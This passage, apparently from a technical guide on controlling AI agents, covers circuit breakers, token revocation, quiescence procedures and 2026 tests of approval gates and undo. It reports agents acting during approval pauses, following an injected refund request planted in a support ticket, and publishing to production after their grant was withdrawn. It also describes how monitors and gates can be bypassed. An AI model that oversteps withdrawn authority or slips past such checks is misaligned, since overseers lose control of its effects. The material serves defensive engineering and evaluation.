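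Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings. Its router was ordinary software, so the case is not evidence of how often AI agents fail. It does show that a limit does little if it only appears in a policy or on a screen, and why stopping the system should come before diagnosing the fault.

### Missed trips and false trips

Even a connected limit can be too high to stop a harmful order. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a cap of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. An order for more than 60 times the normal daily volume could have passed. The SEC found that Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, some of which briefly sent share prices down 99%. After the investigation began, the firm cut some limits from 25 million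 shares to 50,000. It too settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A tight threshold also means the breaker will sometimes stop legitimate work. Suppose the refund agent normally issues two refunds every ten minutes and customers' requests arrive independently. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random arrivals, the probability of ten or more legitimate refunds in a ten-minute period is about 0.005%. With 144 such periods in a day, the breaker would trip falsely about once every five months. If business doubles to four refunds every ten minutes, the probability rises to 0.8%, and the breaker would trip falsely slightly more than once a day.

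Raising the threshold to 20 would almost eliminate them again, but a misdirected agent could then issue $1,000 of refunds before the breaker opened. The shop has to review the number as its business grows. Requests also aren't independent. A pallet of cracked kettles would bring a burst of honest complaints, and the breaker would open just when customers most needed refunds.

Frequent false trips delay refunds, but the greater harm may be that staff who have reset the breaker every day for a month will probably also reset it when something is wrong. A single shop-wide breaker also lets a troublemaker easily stop everyone's refunds by making enough valid claims at once. Separate breakers for each customer and product, plus a shop-wide one with a higher limit, reduce both problems.

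### Harm that never trips the breaker

Rate limits take effect only after some harm has happened. That is tolerable for $50 refunds, but a single $20,000 payment to the wrong account does its harm before there is a rate to measure. A token that expires in five minutes still leaves enough time to make that payment, so the payment needs a cap or approval of its exact effect.

Slow misuse also gets past a circuit breaker. An agent that issues nine wrong refunds every ten minutes never trips a breaker set at ten, but it costs the shop $2,700 an hour until it reaches the daily limit. fintechpov describes an agent that pays other services a fraction of a cent or a few cents at a time for data, and keeps paying for bad answers because it can't tell a stale price from a fresh one. The essay recommends checking what each payment bought before making the next, and cutting off sellers that don't deliver.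 It acknowledges that such payments are still rare.

Several agents can also cause a large loss together while each stays below its own threshold. Five refund agents with separate breakers could issue 45 wrong refunds in ten minutes, worth a total of $2,250, without tripping any breaker. The agents need a shared counter for the same reason they need a shared budget.

### Authority acquired during a task

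An agent can also gain authority by completing a task it was allowed to do. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend $20 to rent a small computer that can read one dataset. It orders exactly that, but the provider sets the computer up with an administrator's credential and access to the open internet. The price is still correct, the mandate is valid and the receipt matches the order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, use this example to show that permission to buy something is different from permission to use what arrives. They prove that no monitor can correctly decide whether to permit use from transaction records alone if identical records can lead to different powers. A spending limit doesn't help when the new resource is free. In another of their examples, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when its policy allows only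 one. A refund may not undo the acquisition either, since the provider may return the money and leave the credential working.

This directly undermines the other controls. The shop's issuer can stop renewing its own tokens, but a new provider's key has its own expiry date, and actions taken with that key may never go through the shop's circuit breaker.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining new credentials. Whatever the provider returns goes first to a broker, a separate program that holds the credential where the agent cannot use it. The broker queries the provider about what the resource can actually do and compares the result with everything the agent already holds. If policy allows the combination, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker. If the provider's information is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays locked. The system counts grants from the same source together,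 so an agent cannot reset its limits by obtaining a new grant.

In a staged test with 18 cases, both legitimate acquisitions went through, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to new software starting without authorisation. The researchers designed the cases and the rules together, so the test mainly shows that the mechanism works as specified. The mechanism depends on providers supplying trustworthy descriptions of what they sell, and on every new resource passing through the broker. An agent that opens an account through a web browser could bypass the broker.

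### When the issuer or breaker is down

These controls are themselves software and will sometimes be unavailable. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the downtime caused by expired credentials. It does remove the risk that someone forgets to renew one, but it makes agents depend on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for 20 minutes, agents with five-minute tokens all stop within five minutes, while an agent that renews a one-hour token every half-hour is not interrupted. Short token lifetimes therefore limit the effect of a fault but allow a brief issuer outage to stop every agent that uses them.

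The same choice is starker with a circuit breaker. If the enforcement point cannot reach the counter, it can either refuse every refund (failing closed) or allow them all (failing open).

The main reason to fail closed is that an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by overloading its server. Other things are also likely to be going wrong during an outage. For refunds, stopping causes only modest disruption, because customers wait a few hours and staff can handle urgent cases by hand.

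But stopping an agent isn't always safe. An agent that blocks stolen cards or pages an on-call engineer prevents harm by acting. Stopping an agent halfway through a product exchange may leave a customer charged for an espresso machine that won't be delivered. A trading firm that blocks every order also blocks the ones that would reduce its exposure. And if every system fails closed when it can't get new credentials, anyone who can take the issuer offline can shut down the business.

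The better default for consequential actions is to fail closed, with narrow exceptions that someone has chosen in advance. The shop could let the agent complete compensating steps for work it has already begun, and give each enforcement point a small allowance that it can track locally. With three enforcement points and an allowance of two $50 refunds each, an outage could cost at most $300 in wrong refunds, if the allowance does not refill until the shared counter is back. A similar allowance would be reckless for $20,000 transfers because even one unchecked transfer could lose too much money.

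## Revocation and the work that outlives it

Suppose the shop finds its refund agent issuing wrong refunds at 2:00 in the morning and doesn't want to wait for the agent's token to expire. It can try revocation, which means withdrawing a grant or credential early. An employee clicks "stop", the screen shows "cancelled", and the agent's program closes, but another wrong refund still leaves the account at 2:20.

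The agent had put that refund in a queue before it stopped, and a different program processes the queue. An agent that has run all evening may also leave behind a retry scheduled for six o'clock, a token it passed to a sub-agent, or an espresso machine it reserved at the warehouse, none of which needs the agent to be running.

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets two conditions for a grant's authority to have ended. Nobody can obtain a new authorisation from the grant, and no authorisation issued earlier can still lead to an effect that the shop's policy rejects. Most stop buttons deal only with the first condition.

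### Five signs that prove too little

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare the events that people might take as proof that an agent's authority has ended. Five of them would look like this at the shop:

| Event | What it establishes | What may still be open |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancel request | The service received the request | The refund itself, and any work the service passed on |
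| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Queued refunds, the six o'clock retry, the sub-agent |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Tokens derived from it, cached decisions, requests a service has already accepted |
| Someone removes a delegation | The sub-agent has lost one source of authority | Messages and reservations created before the removal |
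| One service reports nothing pending | The work that service counts is finished | Work it doesn't count, and messages on their way from elsewhere |

### Cancelling is only a request

MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which one agent hands work to another, both make cancellation cooperative, meaning that the side doing the work decides whether to stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running tool calls, requires a server to acknowledge a cancel request, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still end as "completed". The caller may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancel request. A shop that does this loses the identifier it needs to find out what happened to the refund.

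For ordinary calls under the Model Context Protocol, a server should stop work on a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has finished the work or cannot cancel it. Callers should cancel any request that times out and ignore any response that arrives afterwards. So a shop's refund request can time out and then succeed, and software that follows these rules will ignore the confirmation. The shop then has to look for the refund in the payment company's records.

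Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel a task but does not guarantee success. The caller also has little way to check whether the work has stopped. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the caller sees a task's status but not the tools or plans behind it. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the company's version of the cancel call, tells developers to expect "no more task updates" if the agent supports cancellation. Those updates are messages to the caller, so a task could stop sending them and still be issuing refunds.

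These promises are weak because the work may already have passed its commit point by the time a cancel request arrives, and no protocol message can then undo it.

### How OAuth revokes a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard procedure:

1. The software that holds a token sends it to the authorisation server's revocation address, together with its own credentials.
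2. The server checks that it issued the token to that software.
3. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens and the grant behind them.
4. The server replies with a success code.

The server sends the same success code for a token that was never valid, so an employee who pastes in the wrong string may also see a success message.

The effect of revocation also depends on which token the employee revokes. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a current access token may keep working until it expires even after the employee revokes the refresh token. If the employee revokes only the access token, the refresh token may remain valid, and the software can exchange it for a new access token.

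The revocation may not reach the payment service. Some access tokens are only references, so the service has to query the authorisation server each time it receives one to find out what it permits. Revocation then takes effect at the next request. Self-contained tokens carry their own permissions and expiry time, usually with a digital signature, so the service can check them without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast and keeps working when that server is down, but a revoked token looks the same as a valid one. Unless the server notifies the service some other way, the service will accept the token until it expires.

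The procedure is awkward in an emergency because the software that holds the token must request its revocation. The standard also lets owners and servers withdraw access by other means. The draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once and require a new login before issuing more.

### When a revocation message stops halfway

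Newer systems send revocation messages to the services that need them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when such a message gets only part of the way. They used eight gateways, programs that check an agent's authority before passing its calls to a tool. Two receivers each relayed revocation messages to four of the gateways.

The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked the agent's authority. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the four gateways that did not receive it allowed all 112 of their calls, out of 225 in total, and every one took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate deployments. The proportion depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur.

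Liu and colleagues split revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The message joins a queue for sending.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the old authority.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a stated period.

The first four stages look the same whether or not the gateways enforce the revocation, so monitoring only those stages cannot show whether it worked. The shop needs to get confirmation from each enforcement point and then check the payment company's records.

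A smaller test used a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, on ten tasks. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation message stopped halfway, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 effects.

### Empty queues and fences

Even a service that has applied the revocation may still have old work in progress. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this on three widely used systems by pausing work after it had passed a permission check:

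| System | Sign that the work was over | What happened when the paused work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | No stored or pending messages | It published its result in 30 of 30 trials |
| Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines | The permission was gone | It saved its change in 30 of 30 trials |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Every server had applied the revocation | It wrote its data in 10 of 10 trials |

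He chose the timing to make these failures happen, so the trials show that they are possible but not how common they are.

The Kafka case also exposed a mistake in his first model, which treated revocation as complete once every server had applied it. A valid proof based on that model could still fail to cover the paused write.

He fixed the problem with a fence, a barrier at the receiving service that refuses any effect that depends on withdrawn authority. The fence also waits for earlier requests to finish before it tells the shop that revocation is complete. Those requests may still take effect, but only before that report. In 10 trials with the fence, no old write followed the report, and the authorised work still finished. The test covered one type of write on a fixed set of servers.

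### Root-scoped quiescence

The refund agent works with several services, so closing one is not enough. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing "root-scoped authorisation quiescence". A root is an original source of authority, such as Finance's grant to the refund agent. It is quiescent when the withdrawn authority can no longer cause new effects at the services covered. Work under other roots can continue.

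1. **Retire the epoch.** An epoch is a numbered period of authority. A central ledger retires Finance's epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8. In the same indivisible step, it freezes a list of the services involved and the handoffs still in transit.
2. **Stop new grants.** Nobody can now issue, delegate or widen authority under epoch 7. Epoch 8 gives the agent nothing until Finance makes a new grant.
3. **Install a fence at each service.** From then on, the service refuses any request that relies on epoch 7.
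4. **Account for work in transit.** Every message that one service sent to another under epoch 7 needs a recorded ending.
5. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

Queued work can still go through between steps 1 and 3. Suppose the ledger retires the epoch at 2:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 2:00:04. If a queued refund arrives at 2:00:03, it still goes through, and the service must produce a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before the fence. If the refund arrives at 2:00:05 instead, the service refuses it. Each service uses its own log to determine which came first, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

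Step 4 is necessary because two services can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Each handoff therefore has a unique identifier, and three lists must match item by item:

handoffs sent = handoffs on the frozen list = handoffs with a recorded ending

A handoff ends when the receiving service accepts the work and becomes responsible for accounting for it, when a fence rejects it, or when an enforced deadline passes. Comparing totals would hide errors that cancel each other out, as it did with the shop's 100 refunds.

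| Verdict | When the procedure gives it | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place and all the old work is accounted for | Treat the authority as ended |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows live work, such as an open reservation | Close that work |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

The last two verdicts never become "quiescent" through waiting alone, so the shop may never get that verdict if a service is permanently unreachable.

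### One worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang's main example is a worker that serves two roots, A and B. At the shop, this worker could be an agent that books couriers for both Support (root A) and the warehouse (root B). Support's agent queues a booking and reserves a collection slot, and then the shop withdraws Support's authority. The cancel request is acknowledged, the token is invalid and Support's agent has exited. But the booking agent can still find the message in its queue and turn the reservation into a paid collection.

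The shop could shut down everything that Support had delegated work to, but that would stop the booking agent, and the warehouse's parcels would not be sent. Or it could leave the booking agent running because the warehouse still authorises it, but the agent would then complete Support's booking even though Support's authority had been withdrawn.

*VERA* (2026) offers a rule for which agents should lose their authority. Draw the delegations as a graph G, with arrows leading from each source of authority to the agents it authorises, directly or through others. If reach(G) is the set of agents that some source can reach, removing delegation e should revoke

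reach(G) − reach(G without e)

These are the agents with no remaining path from any source. The booking agent keeps its authority because a path from the warehouse remains. Under this rule, one surviving path is enough, which may not be true under some policies. The rule also applies to agents, not individual jobs, so it doesn't determine what should happen to the booking already in the queue.

Zhu and Wang settle this by recording which combinations of roots would be enough to authorise each job and which combination the job is using.

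| What would authorise the job | What it is using | After the shop withdraws A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A | It must stop |
| A and B together | A and B | It must stop |
| Either A or B | A | It may continue only after switching to B |
| B only | B | It continues |

To switch a job to B, the system must make a new authorisation decision under B's current grant and record the change in one indivisible step. The job must stay the same and have no wider effects than before. Relabelling it as a warehouse job would not be enough.

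### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang built a single-computer version of the procedure and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative comparison, a separate program had scheduled an effect before they tried to stop it. The effect still went through in both cases that used only cancellation, and in the one case that retired the epoch without a fence. The system refused the effect in both cases that retired the epoch and used a fence. It also refused such effects after a restart, and when a second process had loaded the old permissions before the revocation.

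All 17 cases had the outcomes the researchers had registered. A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17 and rejected all 44 altered records. The researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints in those records, so the checker could reject them only by detecting that the recorded events made no sense.

The tests ran without network requests or real providers, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local file. The researchers also chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that the program follows its design, but they show almost nothing about whether a payment company or courier could support it.

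Zhu and Wang also prove that the procedure never gives a false "quiescent" verdict, assuming the list of services is complete, every relevant effect passes a fence, and providers report truthfully. Provider cooperation may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose a courier company offers no fence, no reliable list of its unfinished work and no enforced expiry. An outsider then can't tell whether the company has nothing left to do or still has a delayed booking, so the verdict has to be "indeterminate". A shop that delegates work to opaque A2A agents could often get this verdict, unless the effects that matter must pass through a fence it controls or trusts.

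### Fast revocation or short expiry

The shop can also limit how long withdrawn authority remains usable by issuing tokens that expire quickly. The table compares this with two ways of revoking a token early, assuming that services refuse requests they cannot check.

| | Short expiry, checked locally | Service asks the issuer every time | Issuer sends revocation messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| When new requests stop | When the token expires, if nobody renews it | At the next request | When the message reaches the enforcement point |
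| If the issuer is down | Work continues until tokens expire | All work stops | Work continues until tokens expire, but revocation may be impossible |
| If a revocation message is lost | No effect, since none is needed | No effect, since none is needed | The service accepts the token until it expires |
| Load on the issuer | One renewal per token lifetime | One lookup per request | Renewals, plus messages to every service |

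Checking with the issuer every time gives the most control but depends most heavily on a central service. That may be acceptable for $20,000 transfers, which are rare and can wait. For large numbers of small refunds, short expiry together with revocation messages is probably better, because each covers a weakness of the other.

Let δ be the time a revocation message takes to arrive, q the chance that a service misses it, and τ the life of a token. If the issuer has blocked renewal, the average time for which a service keeps accepting the token is at most

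(1 − q)δ + qτ

Short token expiry is useful even when revocation is normally fast, because a token whose revocation message is lost keeps working until it expires. Suppose revocation messages take two seconds and 1% never arrive. With one-hour tokens, a revoked token keeps working for at most 38 seconds on average, and 36 of those seconds come from the lost messages. Five-minute tokens reduce the average to about 5 seconds.

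Adding a second delivery route also reduces outdated calls, but it can require more messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with 20% suppression of the usual delivery route. Gateways let through 0.9 outdated calls each when messages had an independent repair route, compared with 50.5 when gateways periodically checked a log. At 50% suppression, the repair method let through 1.7 calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages per gateway, compared with 6 for checking the log, which exceeded the overhead limit the researchers had set in advance.

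### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation does not undo what an agent has already committed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone. If a shop's agent has made a refund request that hasn't left the shop, the enforcement point can refuse it. Once the payment company has the request, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel it, and the shop needs the company's cooperation to stop the refund. Once the money has moved, the shop can only try to recover it. Revocation also cannot take back information that the agent has disclosed.

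Revocation can leave an exchange half finished, because the agent also loses the authority to refund the customer. Finance should therefore have a separate credential for such repairs, one that the stop button does not disable.

Any new grant should also account for effects that may already have happened. If Finance restarts the agent at 3:00 with what remains of a $500 budget, and the outcomes of three $50 refunds are still unknown, the agent should start with no more than $350.

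## Laboratory tests of agents, stop controls and undo

A shop that relies on these controls assumes that an approval gate holds an action until someone decides, that an agent will notice when someone withdraws its approval, and that an undo command restores what the agent changed. Researchers tested all three assumptions in 2026, mostly on simulated services, and each assumption failed in some of the tests.

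### Actions that get past a pause

Most software for building agents can pause a run for a person's approval, cancel it, or stop it at a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. He checked four promises that an operator would reasonably read into them:

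1. **Approval.** While a run waits for a decision, none of its consequential actions takes effect.
2. **Rejection.** An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. **Resumption.** When a paused run continues, no action happens twice.
4. **Cancellation.** Once the software reports that a run has stopped or timed out, the run causes no further effects.

None of the six frameworks met every promise that applied to it. Their makers never stated these promises as formal guarantees, so Khan inferred them from the names of the controls and the documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, refers to pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole graph pauses and not just one branch. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

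The tests used small scripted programs with no language model, so the results do not depend on how any model behaves. Each program wrote a log entry at the moment an effect would have reached the outside world. Khan decided before each test what would count as a broken promise.

The most serious failure, found in all five frameworks that have an approval gate, was that pausing one action did not hold back others requested in the same step. CrewAI has no such gate because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Suppose the refund agent requests, in one step, a $400 refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer that her money is on its way. The framework runs the two in parallel, so the gate pauses the refund, but the email goes out before Finance rejects it.

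A faster reviewer could not stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the software lets anyone reject it. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch.

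The frameworks differed more on the other promises.

| Situation | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| A run resumes after approval | Both versions of LangGraph repeat the step from its start, so an action before the pause happens twice | LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI keep a record of finished work |
| An operator cancels a run while a tool is working | In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread still finishes; in LangGraph's JavaScript version, any tool can | LangGraph's Python version, Microsoft and OpenAI stop a tool cleanly if Python can interrupt it |
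| A deadline passes while a tool is working | LangGraph and Microsoft report a timeout, then the action goes through; CrewAI keeps the caller waiting and the action still goes through | LlamaIndex stops it; OpenAI refuses to set a deadline on a tool it cannot interrupt |

The differences suggest that framework makers could avoid most of these failures. Software built to recover from crashes solves only part of the problem, though. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each finished step so that a crashed program can resume where it stopped. Temporal did not repeat finished actions, but a parallel action still went ahead while an approval was pending. Its documentation does not guarantee that parallel actions will wait for approval.

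### How often models trigger the failure

The gap in the approval gate matters only if a model requests a consequential action together with something else. Khan tested how often that leads to an effect during the pause by running the three tasks most likely to provoke it 100 times each with four models. Whenever a model grouped its requests, a real LangGraph workflow ran the approval request and the consequential action in parallel.

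| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

In every run where the model grouped its requests, the action took effect before anyone could reject it. The differences between models therefore come entirely from how often they group requests.

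On ordinary work, GPT-4o and Claude seldom requested a consequential change together with another tool call. Khan recorded 431 turns in which one of these models used tools on τ-bench, a standard test where agents handle simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Of these turns, 71 included a consequential change, and none of those also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a change, and Claude never did. Both models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time.

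That habit depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. τ-bench's reference answers include at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Newer models also group changes. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each requested two changes to a support ticket in a single message. The first change made the approval for the second out of date, but LangChain still carried out both.

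An attacker can also cause a model to group an action with lookups. Khan planted a request for an improper refund in a support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause that was supposed to hold them.

### What an external gate prevents

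Khan's remedy is SoundGate, an enforcement point that runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool causes an effect, it sends the gate a request with the identity of the run and a key for the intended effect. The gate holds the request until a person approves or rejects it, and records rejections. It also blocks any request whose key it has already released and all requests from a cancelled run. Lookups and other harmless work continue while a request is held.

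With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs or the 400 runs with the planted request caused an effect during the pause. This result follows largely from the design, because every effect in the tests had to pass through the gate, which releases nothing before a decision.

It is less clear whether the gate gets in the way of legitimate work. Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with the gate approving every change automatically. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent requested and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change, while the conversations typically lasted about 37 seconds. A gate that saves its records to disk before answering, so that they survive a crash, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on the agent's success rate. Scores with and without the gate differed in eight conversations, but the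 agent scored higher with the gate in three of those, and Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models.

The gate checks actions only from the tools that developers connect to it. If they forget to connect one, its actions go through unchecked. Khan therefore also tested a stricter setup in which the operating system stops the agent's tools from reaching any network address except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it runs, which somebody is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

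During development, randomised testing showed that SoundGate could release one held action twice. A formal check of its design later showed that it could also record an action as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both faults. An enforcement point is ordinary software, so an organisation that relies entirely on one has to test it as thoroughly as it tests the agent.

### Withdrawing approval in the middle of a task

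Finance may approve a refund and then change its mind before the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro tested what models do in that situation as part of his work on commit-time authorization, the rule that an effect needs a complete and current justification when it happens.

One researcher built 18 tasks on small local services. In each task, an agent reads some records, prepares a change and then makes it. Its instructions allow the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still hold. Partway through, the service's owner intervenes by withdrawing the approval or changing something it depended on, such as the version of a record. Depending on the setup, the agent gets no signal, a factual notice with its next result, or a tool for checking the approval's status. Each task has two different interventions, so each model had 36 runs in each setup.

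The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect, on services that did not check authority themselves.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
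| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its results come from a selected set of runs.

The "no signal" column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorised changes.

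Notices worked well for the three strongest models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had requested the change together with the preparation, so the notice came too late. The status tool helped most where the model used it most. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen never did. A shop should therefore notify its agent when an approval is withdrawn rather than wait for the agent to check.

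An agent can also avoid unauthorised actions by refusing nearly everything. In a narrower test, Santos-Grueiro showed models a record, sometimes flagged as out of date, and allowed them only to commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 flagged actions but aborted all 54 harmless ones because it treated them as needing a recheck, which the test did not permit. Qwen committed all 54 harmless actions and 207 of the flagged ones. In the 18-task study, where agents could look things up again, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so excessive caution does not explain its low counts there.

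### Successful tasks without authority

Santos-Grueiro also tested longer coding jobs. Agents fixed two real bugs from the history of Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested and published their fixes. A release service held separate grants for production (the live version) and staging (a trial version). In some runs, the service withdrew the production grant without notice after the agent had read it.

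When the service checked only that the code had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 of these runs. When it also checked the grant, none of their 12 attempts went through. In 11 of those runs the agent published to staging, where it still had permission, and in the remaining run it stopped. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the test does not show that agents would find an authorised alternative by themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything, even when nobody withdrew the grant.

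All the code that the three stronger models published passed its tests, including the unauthorised releases, so testing the finished work would have missed the problem. The τ-bench benchmark missed a similar problem on three tasks in which the customer's permission lapsed just before the agent changed her account. Four of the five models made the change in all three of their runs, and the benchmark gave every one full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent respects limits on its authority.

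The protected services in these studies allowed no unauthorised effects, but this was almost guaranteed because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of each model's protected runs in the 18-task study, the agent could still have finished the task properly, for instance by getting a new approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Refusing a stale request therefore often delays the task rather than preventing its completion, though how often varies considerably between models.

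The model cannot prevent some failures because it has no turn in which to notice them. LangChain's approval feature shows the agent the state of a record when the agent requests a change, waits for a person's approval, and then makes the change without checking the record again. In 23 runs, the record or the approval changed during that wait, and LangChain made all 28 pending changes without authority. In matching runs, a check added at the service blocked all 28 changes.

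### Which actions a reversibility rule would stop

A shop might instead undo mistakes where it can and require approval only for actions it cannot undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested how such a rule would have worked on 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. They compared a guard based on their reversibility classes with a simple rule that requires approval before any action that writes data. Once an agent has read data, the guard also treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

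An attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to one action in 29 of those. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, and the simple rule before 18 of them. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

The gain comes from treating every web page fetch as a possible leak, since a request for a page can carry private data in its address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching as ordinary reading instead, the guard caught 18 of the 29 actions, the same as the simple rule.

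Both rules would also interrupt people often. Of the 770 attack-free runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval under the guard, and 118 under the simple rule. Because the researchers replayed old records, nobody knows whether a person would have refused the 29 harmful actions, or what the agent would have tried next.

### Undo that destroys later work

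Restoring an earlier state is straightforward if nobody has changed anything since. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits the same file after the agent does. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, and each method gave the same result on all four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge the changes |
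|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

Git had a similar problem. After a colleague had saved a newer version, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking first that the agent's version was still the latest prevented this.

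In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also deleted the new row. A test that only compares the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery. At the shop, restoring last night's price list could also erase a correction that a colleague made this morning.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the program. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

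Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't indicate how often recovery fails in practice. They also made the edits one after another, so the tests would not reveal failures that could occur when two people change a record at the same moment.

Restoring the agent's own saved state, often called a checkpoint, brings a different danger because it does not undo what has happened in the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of five frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to a skipped malware check, unauthorised forwarding of email and a double payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, adds that a restored checkpoint can bring back authority that should have lapsed. If the shop restores its refund agent to yesterday's state, the agent may have no record of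 the refunds it issued today, so it needs to compare its records with the payment company's before it starts work.

### A filesystem that delays the damage

Undo is easier if the agent's changes have not yet reached the real files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a filesystem called YoloFS on this idea, after studying 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. It works as follows:

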